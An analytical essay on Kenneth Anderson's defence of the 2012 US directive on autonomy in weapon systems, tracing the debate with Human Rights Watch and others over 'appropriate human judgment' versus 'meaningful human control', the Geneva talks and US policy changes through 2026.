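# Kenneth Anderson on the US directive on autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

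## What Anderson was commenting on: the directive, the call for a ban and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have fielded a few such systems for years, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. The public argument about them began in November 2012. On the 19th, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report calling for a treaty to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before any state had built one. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which allowed work on autonomy in weapons to continue, subject to testing, legal review and, for some systems, approval by senior officials. Governments began discussing the subject in Geneva in May 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, and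 the talks have continued since.

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington who writes on the laws of war and on weapons technology, had commented on both documents before November 2012 was out. Much of the commentary appeared first on law blogs. Anderson was also a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in those years and sat on a Hoover Institution task force on national security and law. The usual co-author was Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, who had earlier held senior policy posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, joined them for one paper. Anderson's writings on the subject include:

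- April 2012 in draft, December 2012 in print: Anderson and Waxman (2012), *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, an essay in the journal *Policy Review*.
- 26 November 2012: Anderson and Waxman (2012), *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, on the blog Lawfare.
- 26 and 27 November 2012, Anderson alone: two posts on the blog Opinio Juris, *Human Rights Watch Report on Autonomous Weapons* and *DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"* (2012).
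- December 2012, Anderson alone: a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy comparing the report with the directive, and an annotated reading list on Lawfare, *Readings* (2012).
- April 2013: Anderson and Waxman, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a longer essay for the Hoover Institution.
- April 2013, Anderson alone: a post introducing that essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), on Opinio Juris, with a fuller version on The Volokh Conspiracy.
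- 2014: Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*.
- 2017: Anderson and Waxman (2017), *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook.

### The law that already applied

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers every weapon, including those that no treaty names. Anderson and Waxman's 2017 chapter goes through three of its rules on attacks. Distinction obliges attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, using reasonable judgment in the circumstances. Proportionality obliges them to weigh the civilian harm and military advantage they can reasonably expect, and forbids the attack if the harm would be excessive relative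 to the advantage. Under the rule on precautions in attack, they must also take all feasible steps to spare civilians. The law judges a commander's decision on the information available at the time.

These rules are much harder to satisfy in some places than in others. A fight between two military aircraft over the open ocean raises almost no question of distinction, because no civilians are there. The same rule is very hard to follow in a city, where fighters and residents mix.

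All of this concerns the use of a weapon. A weapon can also be unlawful in itself, in which case no one may use it anywhere, and here the law applies different tests. Anderson and colleagues list three:

- The weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that even in the uses for which its makers designed it, nobody could direct it at lawful targets only.
- It is of a nature to cause combatants unnecessary suffering. Shells that scatter glass splinters, which an X-ray cannot find in the wound, are the usual example.
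- Its harmful effects escape control once someone has released it, as with a biological agent.

Few weapons fail any of the three. The usual violation is the unlawful use of a lawful weapon. A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowd commits a crime, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon. In a reply to the Human Rights Watch report, Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the law of war at the Naval War College, insisted that a weapon is illegal in itself only if the law prohibits the weapon and not just some uses of it.

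States are supposed to conduct a weapons review to determine whether a new weapon is lawful before they field it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore clear a weapon for some settings and rule it out for others. A commander who orders an attack with an approved weapon must still apply the targeting rules, because the review does not settle whether that attack is lawful.

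The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its armed forces have long run similar reviews. It is not entirely clear whether the United States accepts the duty to conduct them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Anderson wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy in December 2012 that it does. He and his colleagues were more careful in their 2014 paper, writing that neither the United States nor Israel appears to have given an official view on every aspect of Article 36.

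### The 2012 directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is an internal Department of Defense order that binds the military services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. The department made administrative changes to the directive in 2017 and reissued it in January 2023.

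The directive covers design, development, purchase, testing, fielding and use, and applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions and mines.

The rest of the directive depends on its definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator; to engage a target is to attack it. This includes human-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input but let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. It can still find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected,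 time the shot and home in at the end, as long as a person controls the decision about which targets to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will find only the targets they chose.

So the dividing line is target selection, regardless of how intelligent the machine is or how far away its operator is.

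The directive's policy sentence requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement concerns design and does not oblige a person to approve each attack. None of the glossary's thirteen entries explains "appropriate".

More concrete duties follow from it. The services must verify the hardware and software and test the whole system under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Testing has to show three things:

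- that the weapon works as expected
- that it finishes an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else breaks off or asks for further human input
- that it is robust enough to keep down failures which could lead to unintended attacks or let outsiders take control.

If engineers change the system after its initial operational tests, they must check that the safety features still work and test any new operating state separately. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily and see the system's status, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise appropriate judgment, and they periodically review training and doctrine. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties,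 safety rules and rules of engagement.

These duties apply to every weapon within the directive's scope, but the department exempted three classes of weapon and use from senior approval. Everything else needs approval from three officials: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

| Weapon | Intended use | Who approves |
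|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Any kind of force. If the weapon is on an unmanned platform and loses contact with its operators, it must not go on to attack targets that no authorised operator had selected | Ordinary procurement channels |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Defence of manned bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, but not the selection of humans as targets | Ordinary procurement channels |
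| Autonomous | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack | Ordinary procurement channels |
| Autonomous or semi-autonomous | Any other use | All three officials, before formal development and again before fielding |

At the first stage, the three officials must be satisfied that the design will allow appropriate human judgment and addresses the risk of failure and loss of control, that adequate tests are planned, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, the system, its controls and its crews must have shown that they allow such judgment, tests must have measured performance under realistic conditions, and the legal review must be complete. Field commanders need the same approval to modify an existing weapon if the modification takes it outside the exempt classes.

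In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive all of these requirements except the legal review. The last row of the table also implies that the directive does not forbid a weapon that selects human beings as targets and kills them on its own, but refers it to the three officials.

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, shows how the categories work. Anderson and Waxman name it among the autonomous systems already in service. Its operators activate it and can override it, but missiles arrive too fast for a person to choose each target. That makes it a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and it falls within the second exemption because it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks. The exemption would not apply if the same gun were on a ship without a crew or were set to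 select people as targets.

The armed drones of the period looked more futuristic but were less autonomous. Anderson and Waxman wrote that a human controller had to fire the weapon in real time and that pilots on the ground still flew the aircraft. A drone armed with a homing missile that attacks only targets the controller has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval, provided that it does not start choosing targets when the radio link fails. The directive does not cover missiles that the controller guides with a laser.

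### The call for a ban and the Geneva forum

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published two days before the directive, sorts robotic weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the robot attacks only on command. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a human supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and uses force without human input. The report uses "fully autonomous weapon" to mean any out-of-the-loop weapon, as well as any on-the-loop weapon with so little supervision that the human is effectively out of the loop.

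Human Rights Watch's term, "fully autonomous weapons", is narrower than the directive's. Human Rights Watch wrote that such weapons did not yet exist, and cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. It treated automatic defences against incoming munitions, such as the Phalanx, as precursors, whereas the Pentagon's definition counts the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch argued in the report that such machines could not comply with distinction, proportionality or military necessity, and that they would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers. It also argued that they could make it easier for leaders to go to war, and that no one could fairly be held responsible for what they did. It therefore called on every state to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty, to pass national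 laws and policies to the same effect, and to review, from the start of development, technologies and components that could lead to such weapons. It also called on roboticists to draw up a professional code of conduct.

States took up the subject of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The convention itself contains mainly general provisions. The restrictions are in annexed protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. To add a protocol, the parties negotiate a text and adopt it at a conference. In practice they do this by consensus, so a single state can hold it up. A new protocol takes effect once twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it.

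The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the nearest precedent for the ban Human Rights Watch wanted. Anderson and colleagues call it the leading example of a ban on an advanced weapon that no one had yet deployed, and note that it is narrow, covering only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, began in April 2013. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in May 2014. The 2017 chapter by Anderson and Waxman dates the first such meeting to 2013, but that was the year the parties agreed to hold it. The meeting was informal and could not adopt a protocol. One of the main ideas discussed was "meaningful human control", a standard proposed in 2013 by Article 36,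 a British group named after the weapons-review provision.

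## "Appropriate levels of human judgment": Anderson's defence of the directive

Anderson endorsed the directive within a week, first on Opinio Juris and then in a longer version on The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote both posts alone but reported that Waxman also approved. Their joint essay *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* had urged states to build their own standards into weapons as automation advanced in small steps. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist at *Wired*, remarked that the Pentagon now seemed to be doing that and that the two professors ought to be pleased, and Anderson replied that they were.

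### Two kinds of review

Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon both wanted reviewers to examine weapons technology from the start of design. Anderson's central argument was that their reviewers would do different jobs, and he thought Human Rights Watch was trying "to mix absolute apples with incremental oranges". Because the proposed treaty would ban development as well as use, Human Rights Watch's reviewers would have to decide whether the ban already applied to a given technology. The Pentagon's reviewers would determine whether a system, as it stood, left people an appropriate role, and whether it would still do so once finished.

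The 2012 directive and the ban would treat some weapons differently. Suppose a crewed warship has a gun whose radar finds incoming missiles and ranks them by threat, and an officer picks each target. The directive classes this as a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing but no senior approval. The ban would not cover it, because a human is in the loop, but Human Rights Watch's reviewers would still have to consider whether the ranking software could lead to a fully autonomous weapon later.

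Several missiles may arrive within seconds, so the engineers next let the gun fire by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. The gun is now a human-supervised autonomous weapon, like the Phalanx, and still needs no senior approval, though the navy must test the new mode and train crews to use it. Human Rights Watch would allow this gun as well. In its 2013 review of the directive, the group called such defences automatic rather than autonomous, because they carry out pre-programmed steps in a structured environment, and it did not expect a ban to cover them. This answers, at least for missile defences, Anderson's complaint in December 2012 that much of what the group wanted to ban was merely "highly automated".

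Now suppose the navy connects the same software to longer-range missiles and lets it search a stretch of sea, unsupervised, for hostile boats to attack. Human Rights Watch's reviewers would have to stop the project. Ideally they would have stopped it earlier, at whichever component was leading to such a weapon, though Anderson found the 2012 report unclear about where "development" begins. Under the directive, the project goes to the three senior officials. Since the word "appropriate" does not settle the matter, they might approve it on the ground that a commander chooses the area, the duration and the type of boat, or they might equally insist on a supervisor or refuse.

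Anderson also could not tell whether the proposed ban would reach robotics research outside the weapons industry. By April 2013, people at Human Rights Watch had told Anderson that they did not want their call for a ban read in extreme ways. Anderson answered on The Volokh Conspiracy that such limits counted only if they were put in writing. A footnote in the group's review of the directive, dated the same month, specifies that a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons would not be a ban on all fully autonomous robotics. That settles the question about civilian research but does not identify the step at which work on the warship's gun would have become illegal.

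### Why Anderson wanted an open standard

Anderson's first reason was that the Pentagon meant its standard to apply to all its weapons, so it used a general phrase and let the people reviewing each system decide what the phrase required. An officer with a stop button may provide enough human judgment for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water, but far too little for a weapon in a crowded street.

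The second was uncertainty about technology. Anderson praised the directive because it did not "prejudge how technology will change", and contrasted it with Human Rights Watch's claim that machines would never be good enough at the judgments targeting requires. He asked how a human rights organisation could be sure of that for the next fifty or two hundred years. If the claim was wrong, a ban would also rule out weapons that might have spared civilians.

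Anderson also valued the directive's attention to the people who operate weapons, who can make two opposite mistakes. They may let the machine make a decision that its designers meant for a human, or they may intervene when doing so is likely to cause serious errors and civilian harm, as when a panicked officer overrides a gun that has correctly ignored an airliner. A rule that simply demanded more human involvement would help prevent the first mistake but could make the second more common.

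Finally, a weapon can acquire autonomy that nobody planned. Anderson noted that changes to non-weapon systems may have unintended effects on weapon systems. An update to the warship's radar, for instance, might change what the gun treats as a missile. In April 2013 he wrote that the directive was meant in part to ensure that any autonomous function was "intentional and not inadvertent", had passed design, operational and legal review, and would work in the setting the department intended it for.

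In the same post, Anderson set out the moral premise behind these practical reasons, which was that morality does not require a human to do the targeting, as long as whatever does it, human or machine, can comply with the laws of war. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who supported a ban, held that a human being is essential both to selecting a target and to attacking it. This disagreement largely explains the one over the directive. Someone who accepts Anderson's premise can also accept that the appropriate level of human judgment might be very low for some weapons, which Asaro's premise rules out however carefully the Pentagon reviews them.

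Anderson thought that the philosophical question had little to do with the weapons the Pentagon wanted, which were mostly for use against other machines, such as defences against swarms of missiles too fast for a human to react to. The legal issue they raised was whether falling debris would cause excessive harm to civilians. This is a fair description of the systems then in service. But the directive also provides for the approval of weapons that select people as targets, and the case for an open standard is weaker there, because reading "appropriate" too generously would do much more harm.

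### How much the wording permits

In December 2012, Anderson acknowledged on The Volokh Conspiracy that "appropriate" might be what let the directive cover so many different systems, or might be "just a weasel-word that can mean anything to anybody", and added that the difficulty lay in the details. Anderson still expected critics to appreciate that the department had combined legal review with training and the study of how systems interact.

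Anderson's paraphrases did not clarify the phrase. The posts of November and December describe the standard as appropriate human "control", but the directive's policy sentence uses "judgment". A commander who weighs the risks and then launches a weapon has exercised judgment, but may have no control over the weapon afterwards. The choice between the two words later became a major dispute in Geneva.

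In the week the directive came out, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that it offered "more ambiguity and flexibility than structure". Senior officials could override its limits, and it did not require every autonomous weapon to have a human supervisor who could shut it down. Carpenter also doubted that confining machines to attacks on equipment would protect people, because a weapon that destroys a generator may kill dialysis patients. Carpenter did find one firm provision, the mandatory legal review, and predicted that it would force the Pentagon to confront human rights groups' arguments.

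Mark Gubrud made the more detailed case for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which also wanted a ban. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, pointed out that the Pentagon had written a separate set of guidelines for approving weapons that target people, which suggested that approval "would not be extraordinary". In a later ICRAC article, *US killer robot policy*, he argued that because the directive never defines appropriate judgment, a commander might meet the standard by deciding to send out a robot and letting it choose whom to attack.

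Gubrud thought the semi-autonomous category was just as loosely defined. The directive does not specify what an operator must do to "select" a target, so a spoken OK or a gesture might count. At the first stage of the imagined gun, the officer could do no more than nod at the target the software ranked highest, and the weapon would still need no senior approval. Removing the officer would then take only what Gubrud called a trivial modification.

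In 2013 Human Rights Watch was kinder to the directive than either of them. It called the policy "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with waivers. That reading is hard to defend, because the directive lets the three officials approve such weapons at any time, and a Defense Department spokesman told Gubrud that it was "not a moratorium on anything". But Human Rights Watch raised a useful question about the wording when it asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen supervised weapons would be exercising an appropriate level of judgment. The group admitted that the level was hard to define then, but said the department would have to define it if it pursued greater autonomy.

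Anderson's reply to part of this is that a single definition would be either too strict for missile defence or too lax for weapons used in a city, and that the law of war applies to every weapon whatever "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch's admission that a definition was difficult supports him. But his posts offer no test for when the human role has become too small, so they don't resolve the case of the operator with a dozen weapons. They also don't rule out Gubrud's reading, in which the last human judgment comes at launch.

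They also leave open how anyone outside the Pentagon could tell whether the reviews were working. Anderson and Waxman's 2012 essay had called for transparent standards, and Anderson acknowledged in December 2012 that the department could "get locked inside its own epistemic community" and would benefit from a serious outside critic. The department disclosed little in the years that followed. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, according to a later analysis by Human Rights Watch, and in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the department was still not discussing them that October. So for at least the first six years no senior review had clarified what "appropriate" meant, and the public has no example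 of one since.

### The forecast and US policy since 2012

Anderson ended the Volokh Conspiracy version of the November post by saying that the directive's approach "will prevail" and had no serious competition. In the more measured Opinio Juris version, Anderson expected countries developing automated military technology to take this approach, "and not just the US".

Within the United States the prediction held up well for a decade. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the revision, said in 2022 that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and the Department of Defense reissued it on 25 January 2023 with the policy sentence on human judgment intact. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, went through the new text line by line. Paul Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original. The main changes were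 these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Same words |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Changes to a weapon that already has senior approval | No detailed guidance on which changes require new approval | New approval if changes to its algorithms, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures take it beyond the old one |
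| Supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles and vessels | Senior approval | No senior approval, if they attack only equipment |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Must follow the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI; relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology |
| Weapons exempt from senior approval | No duty to record why | Officials must document why |

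Anderson could cite several of these as evidence that an open standard can keep up with technology. Modern machine learning took off only after the first directive, and the department added requirements for it without rewriting the policy sentence. The last row is less favourable, because according to Scharre nothing in the procurement process before 2023 required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. The continuous scrutiny that Anderson admired in 2012 therefore depended on someone thinking to ask for it.

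The critics could point out that in 2023 the department relaxed its oversight of weapons on crewless vessels without changing the words "appropriate levels of human judgment". The navy can now put the imagined gun on a crewless ship without senior approval, as long as an operator supervises the gun. Scharre noted that this exemption is not confined to fast or massed attacks.

Human Rights Watch found that the department had also loosened the glossary's definition of "unintended engagement". In 2012 the term meant a use of force that damaged people or objects the operators had not meant to target. It now means a use of force *against* such people or objects. The group reads the new definition as excluding incidental damage, which would include damage from the falling debris that Anderson had named as the practical problem with missile defence. A Pentagon official told the group that the department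 had meant to broaden the definition. The department also deleted several references to "control" because, the official said, the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment".

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a memo on speeding up its use of AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that the memo "apparently removed" the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment. But the memo does not amend the directive, and it mentions neither the directive nor human judgment.

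The memo does give the department ways to weaken the requirement. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, though the memo does not say so. The memo also orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its instructions, one of which is to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) said the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, which is a more accurate description of its effect than Human Rights Watch's.

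The memo also led to a dispute over who sets the limits. It required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement that referred to the department's existing policy on human control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy.

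On autonomous weapons, this dispute repeated the argument of 2012 in a commercial setting. Anthropic wanted a fixed limit, and the Pentagon wanted to rely on the law and its own policy. That policy allows fully autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them, so it gives a supplier no assurance that the department will never use its models in such weapons.

The directive remained in force through all this. Mako and Al-Thani described it in May as the foundation of the US approach. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The order calls for AI that is "controllable" and respects the chain of command, but it does not require the department to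 keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, which leaves the 2023 text in place.

In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects using AI, including weapons projects, did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Anderson's defence of the directive assumes that reviewers apply it seriously, so findings like this weaken his defence more than the vagueness of the word "appropriate" does.

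Anderson's forecast has held up less well abroad. Anderson expected the United States to set the tone for the few countries that both design advanced weapons and take legal review seriously, and in December 2012 named Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel as places where campaigners would have less influence than in Western Europe. The claim that the US approach had no serious competition no longer holds. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". This does not show that the countries Anderson had in mind have rejected the American model, because a state can support such a treaty and still run its weapons programme much as the Pentagon does. Mako and Al-Thani write that the US position shapes the doctrine of its allies, but they name no ally that has adopted the directive's standard.

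## "Meaningful human control": why Anderson rejected it, and the replies

The standard of human control that those states support goes back to *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy that the group Article 36 published in April 2013. A defence minister had just told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and had said this would be lawful if the controlling system properly applied the law of armed conflict. Article 36 asked the government to specify how much control it was promising.

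Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which required more than setting the parameters of a mission. The people in charge needed adequate information about the target area, the proposed targets and the likely effects. An operator had to start the attack with a positive action, and those responsible had to answer for the outcome. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon carried out further attacks that each required a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

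Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Heather Roff, who worked on it with Moyes from 2014, later wrote in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that he had privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate. Their fullest account of it is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for the Geneva delegates. It rests on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding why, is not in control. Roff and Moyes wanted control built into design and training before a war, into attacks during it, and into accountability afterwards. Where a weapon works faster than people can, they allowed another system or process to intervene instead.

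Other users of the phrase dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people might now mean control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions or over single attacks. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, compared several definitions, including one from ICRAC and one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose primer is CNAS (2015). They give different results for a warship's missile defence such as the Phalanx:

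| Version | What it requires | Would the ship's gun pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Information, a positive action to start each attack, accountability | Probably, if the crew limits where and when it runs and a volley of missiles counts as one attack |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate on the target, a way to abort quickly | No, because the missiles arrive too fast |
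| CNAS, 2015 | Informed decisions, enough information to judge legality, a tested weapon and a trained crew | Yes |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely action and possible intervention, accountability | Probably |

### Whether anyone can draw the line

Anderson's first objection appears in the 2014 paper with Reisner and Waxman, and it applies to a ban as much as to a minimum level of control. Anderson and colleagues argued in three steps:

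1. Automation comes in degrees. Even between supervised and unsupervised weapons there are others, such as a robot that fires by itself but asks permission when it expects civilian harm above a certain level.
2. The technology is much the same throughout, so engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one.
3. What a supervisor really contributes depends on staffing, training and the conditions of the fight, none of which an outsider can see by looking at the weapon.

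They concluded that states would find any such rule very hard to draw and enforce, and easy to get around.

Anderson developed the point as sole author in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016). Anderson now thought it was a mistake to treat autonomy as something a machine either has or lacks. The "system" is always a human and a machine together, and this view leaves out the people who designed the machine and set its targeting criteria. It also ignores differences between functions. A weapon might choose its own targets when they are missiles but not people, or in clear weather but not in a storm. It might home in on a target unaided after a person has chosen its target list. So anyone who calls a weapon autonomous has to specify which function they mean.

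Anderson's defence of the directive faces a difficulty, because the categorical definition he called "fundamentally flawed" is, by his own account, the Pentagon's, and the directive uses it to decide which weapons need senior approval. If the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is too blurred for a treaty, Pentagon officials will have trouble with it too. Anderson could reply that a mistake matters less in the directive, because the category only determines who reviews the weapon, and that the directive's exemptions already distinguish between missiles and people as targets. Both points are fair, but a weapon in the wrong category can miss senior review.

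*Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (Anderson and Waxman, 2012) contains an early reply from Malinowski, of Human Rights Watch. He accepted that autonomy would advance in small steps but denied that this would hide the point at which the machine takes over. He wrote that the US military understands the difference between a person making life-or-death decisions and a machine making them. He also argued that the overlap with civilian technology did not rule out a ban, since states had banned blinding lasers despite a similar overlap.

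Malinowski is right that people can draw a line on a continuum, as they do with speed limits. In their short answer, Anderson and Waxman turned to enforcement instead. They doubted that a treaty would restrain the states that worried them most, noting that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not stopped Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, from acquiring chemical weapons. But Syria did not join that convention until 2013, which weakens the example.

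Roff and Moyes have a better reply to the 2014 argument. They concede that where to draw the line is a political choice, but they apply the rule to attacks rather than machines. A navy would break such a rule by using its gun for attacks that no commander had judged, not merely by deleting the override from the gun's software, so it matters much less that the software is easy to change. Outsiders would still struggle to check compliance. But nobody can tell by inspecting a bomb whether a commander weighed the civilian harm before dropping it, and Anderson does not propose to abandon proportionality for that reason.

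### Redundant or inconsistent

Anderson's other objection would stand even if everyone agreed on a line. Anderson set it out alone in 2016, as a dilemma:

1. The basic principles of the law of armed conflict (necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity) exist to protect people, and they assess weapons and tactics by their effects.
2. If human control matters because it improves those effects, the law already requires it, and the new standard is redundant.
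3. If the standard requires anything more, it must be that a human takes part in targeting whether or not this reduces harm.
4. Sometimes a machine may do less harm than a human would. The standard would then forbid the less harmful attack, which is inconsistent with the purpose of the law.

Anderson objects that a rule requiring meaningful human control specifies a "who" and not just a "what". His objection rests on a moral premise he set out on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2013, that the "package", human or machine, is "not morally controlling". Anderson and Waxman proposed in 2017 that any new rules be neutral between human and machine. They wrote that the principle of humanity is about protecting people in war and does not require humans to operate the weapons.

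The ship's missile defence gun gives the argument some support. Anderson calls the operator who supervises such a gun "more decorative than real", and without the gun the ship might sink in the opening exchange. ICRAC's requirement of time to deliberate would therefore lead to sailors' deaths and, far out at sea, make no civilian safer. Article 36's version avoids this result. In 2013 the group discussed these guns and noted the usual argument that they are legal because operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the guns run. But a competent weapons review would consider the same things, so Anderson can fairly ask what the standard adds.

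Few civilians are at risk in that example, so here is an invented one. An army expects to make 1,000 strikes, most of them on open roads and some near a market. The table shows how many of them would hit civilians by mistake.

| | Soldiers choose the targets | A machine chooses the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 900 strikes on open roads | 36 | 2 |
| 100 strikes near the market | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

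Suppose a rule requires an officer to approve every target the machine picks, and the resulting delays and mistaken overrides raise the number of strikes on civilians from 10 to 25. The rule would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds.

Suppose the rule only requires a commander to judge each attack beforehand. Using that judgment, the commander can send the machine to the roads and the soldiers to the market, which reduces the total to 6, a better result than either column. Anderson could answer that the duty to take precautions already requires this choice, and he would probably be right. So on these figures the looser rule does not conflict with the law, and the remaining question is whether it is worth writing down.

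The example also assumes that somebody knows the error rates. Without reliable rates, Anderson cannot make his neutral comparison between human and machine. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), Roff argued that commanders would struggle to know the likely effects of weapons that keep learning, and that this made such weapons unacceptable.

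### Is the law only about effects?

Peter Asaro objected to the first premise. He read the 1977 protocol and other treaties as presupposing that human beings, as moral agents, do the targeting, though he claimed only that this idea was implicit. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson called this a "thoughtful and creative reading" but, as a lawyer concerned with the law as it stands, was not persuaded.

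Article 36 argued similarly that a person has to make a moral judgment about civilian harm, because nobody can specify exactly when it becomes excessive, and that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to. Speaking for the group, Thomas Nash (2014) told delegates in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that the law requires commanders to make "deliberative case by case judgements" on the legality of individual attacks. He wanted a new treaty to make this requirement explicit.

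The law supports this view more than Anderson allowed, because it governs decisions as well as effects. Roff and Moyes pointed out that the protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Proportionality also depends on what the commander expected, so a reckless attack can be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody, and a careful one that goes badly wrong can be lawful.

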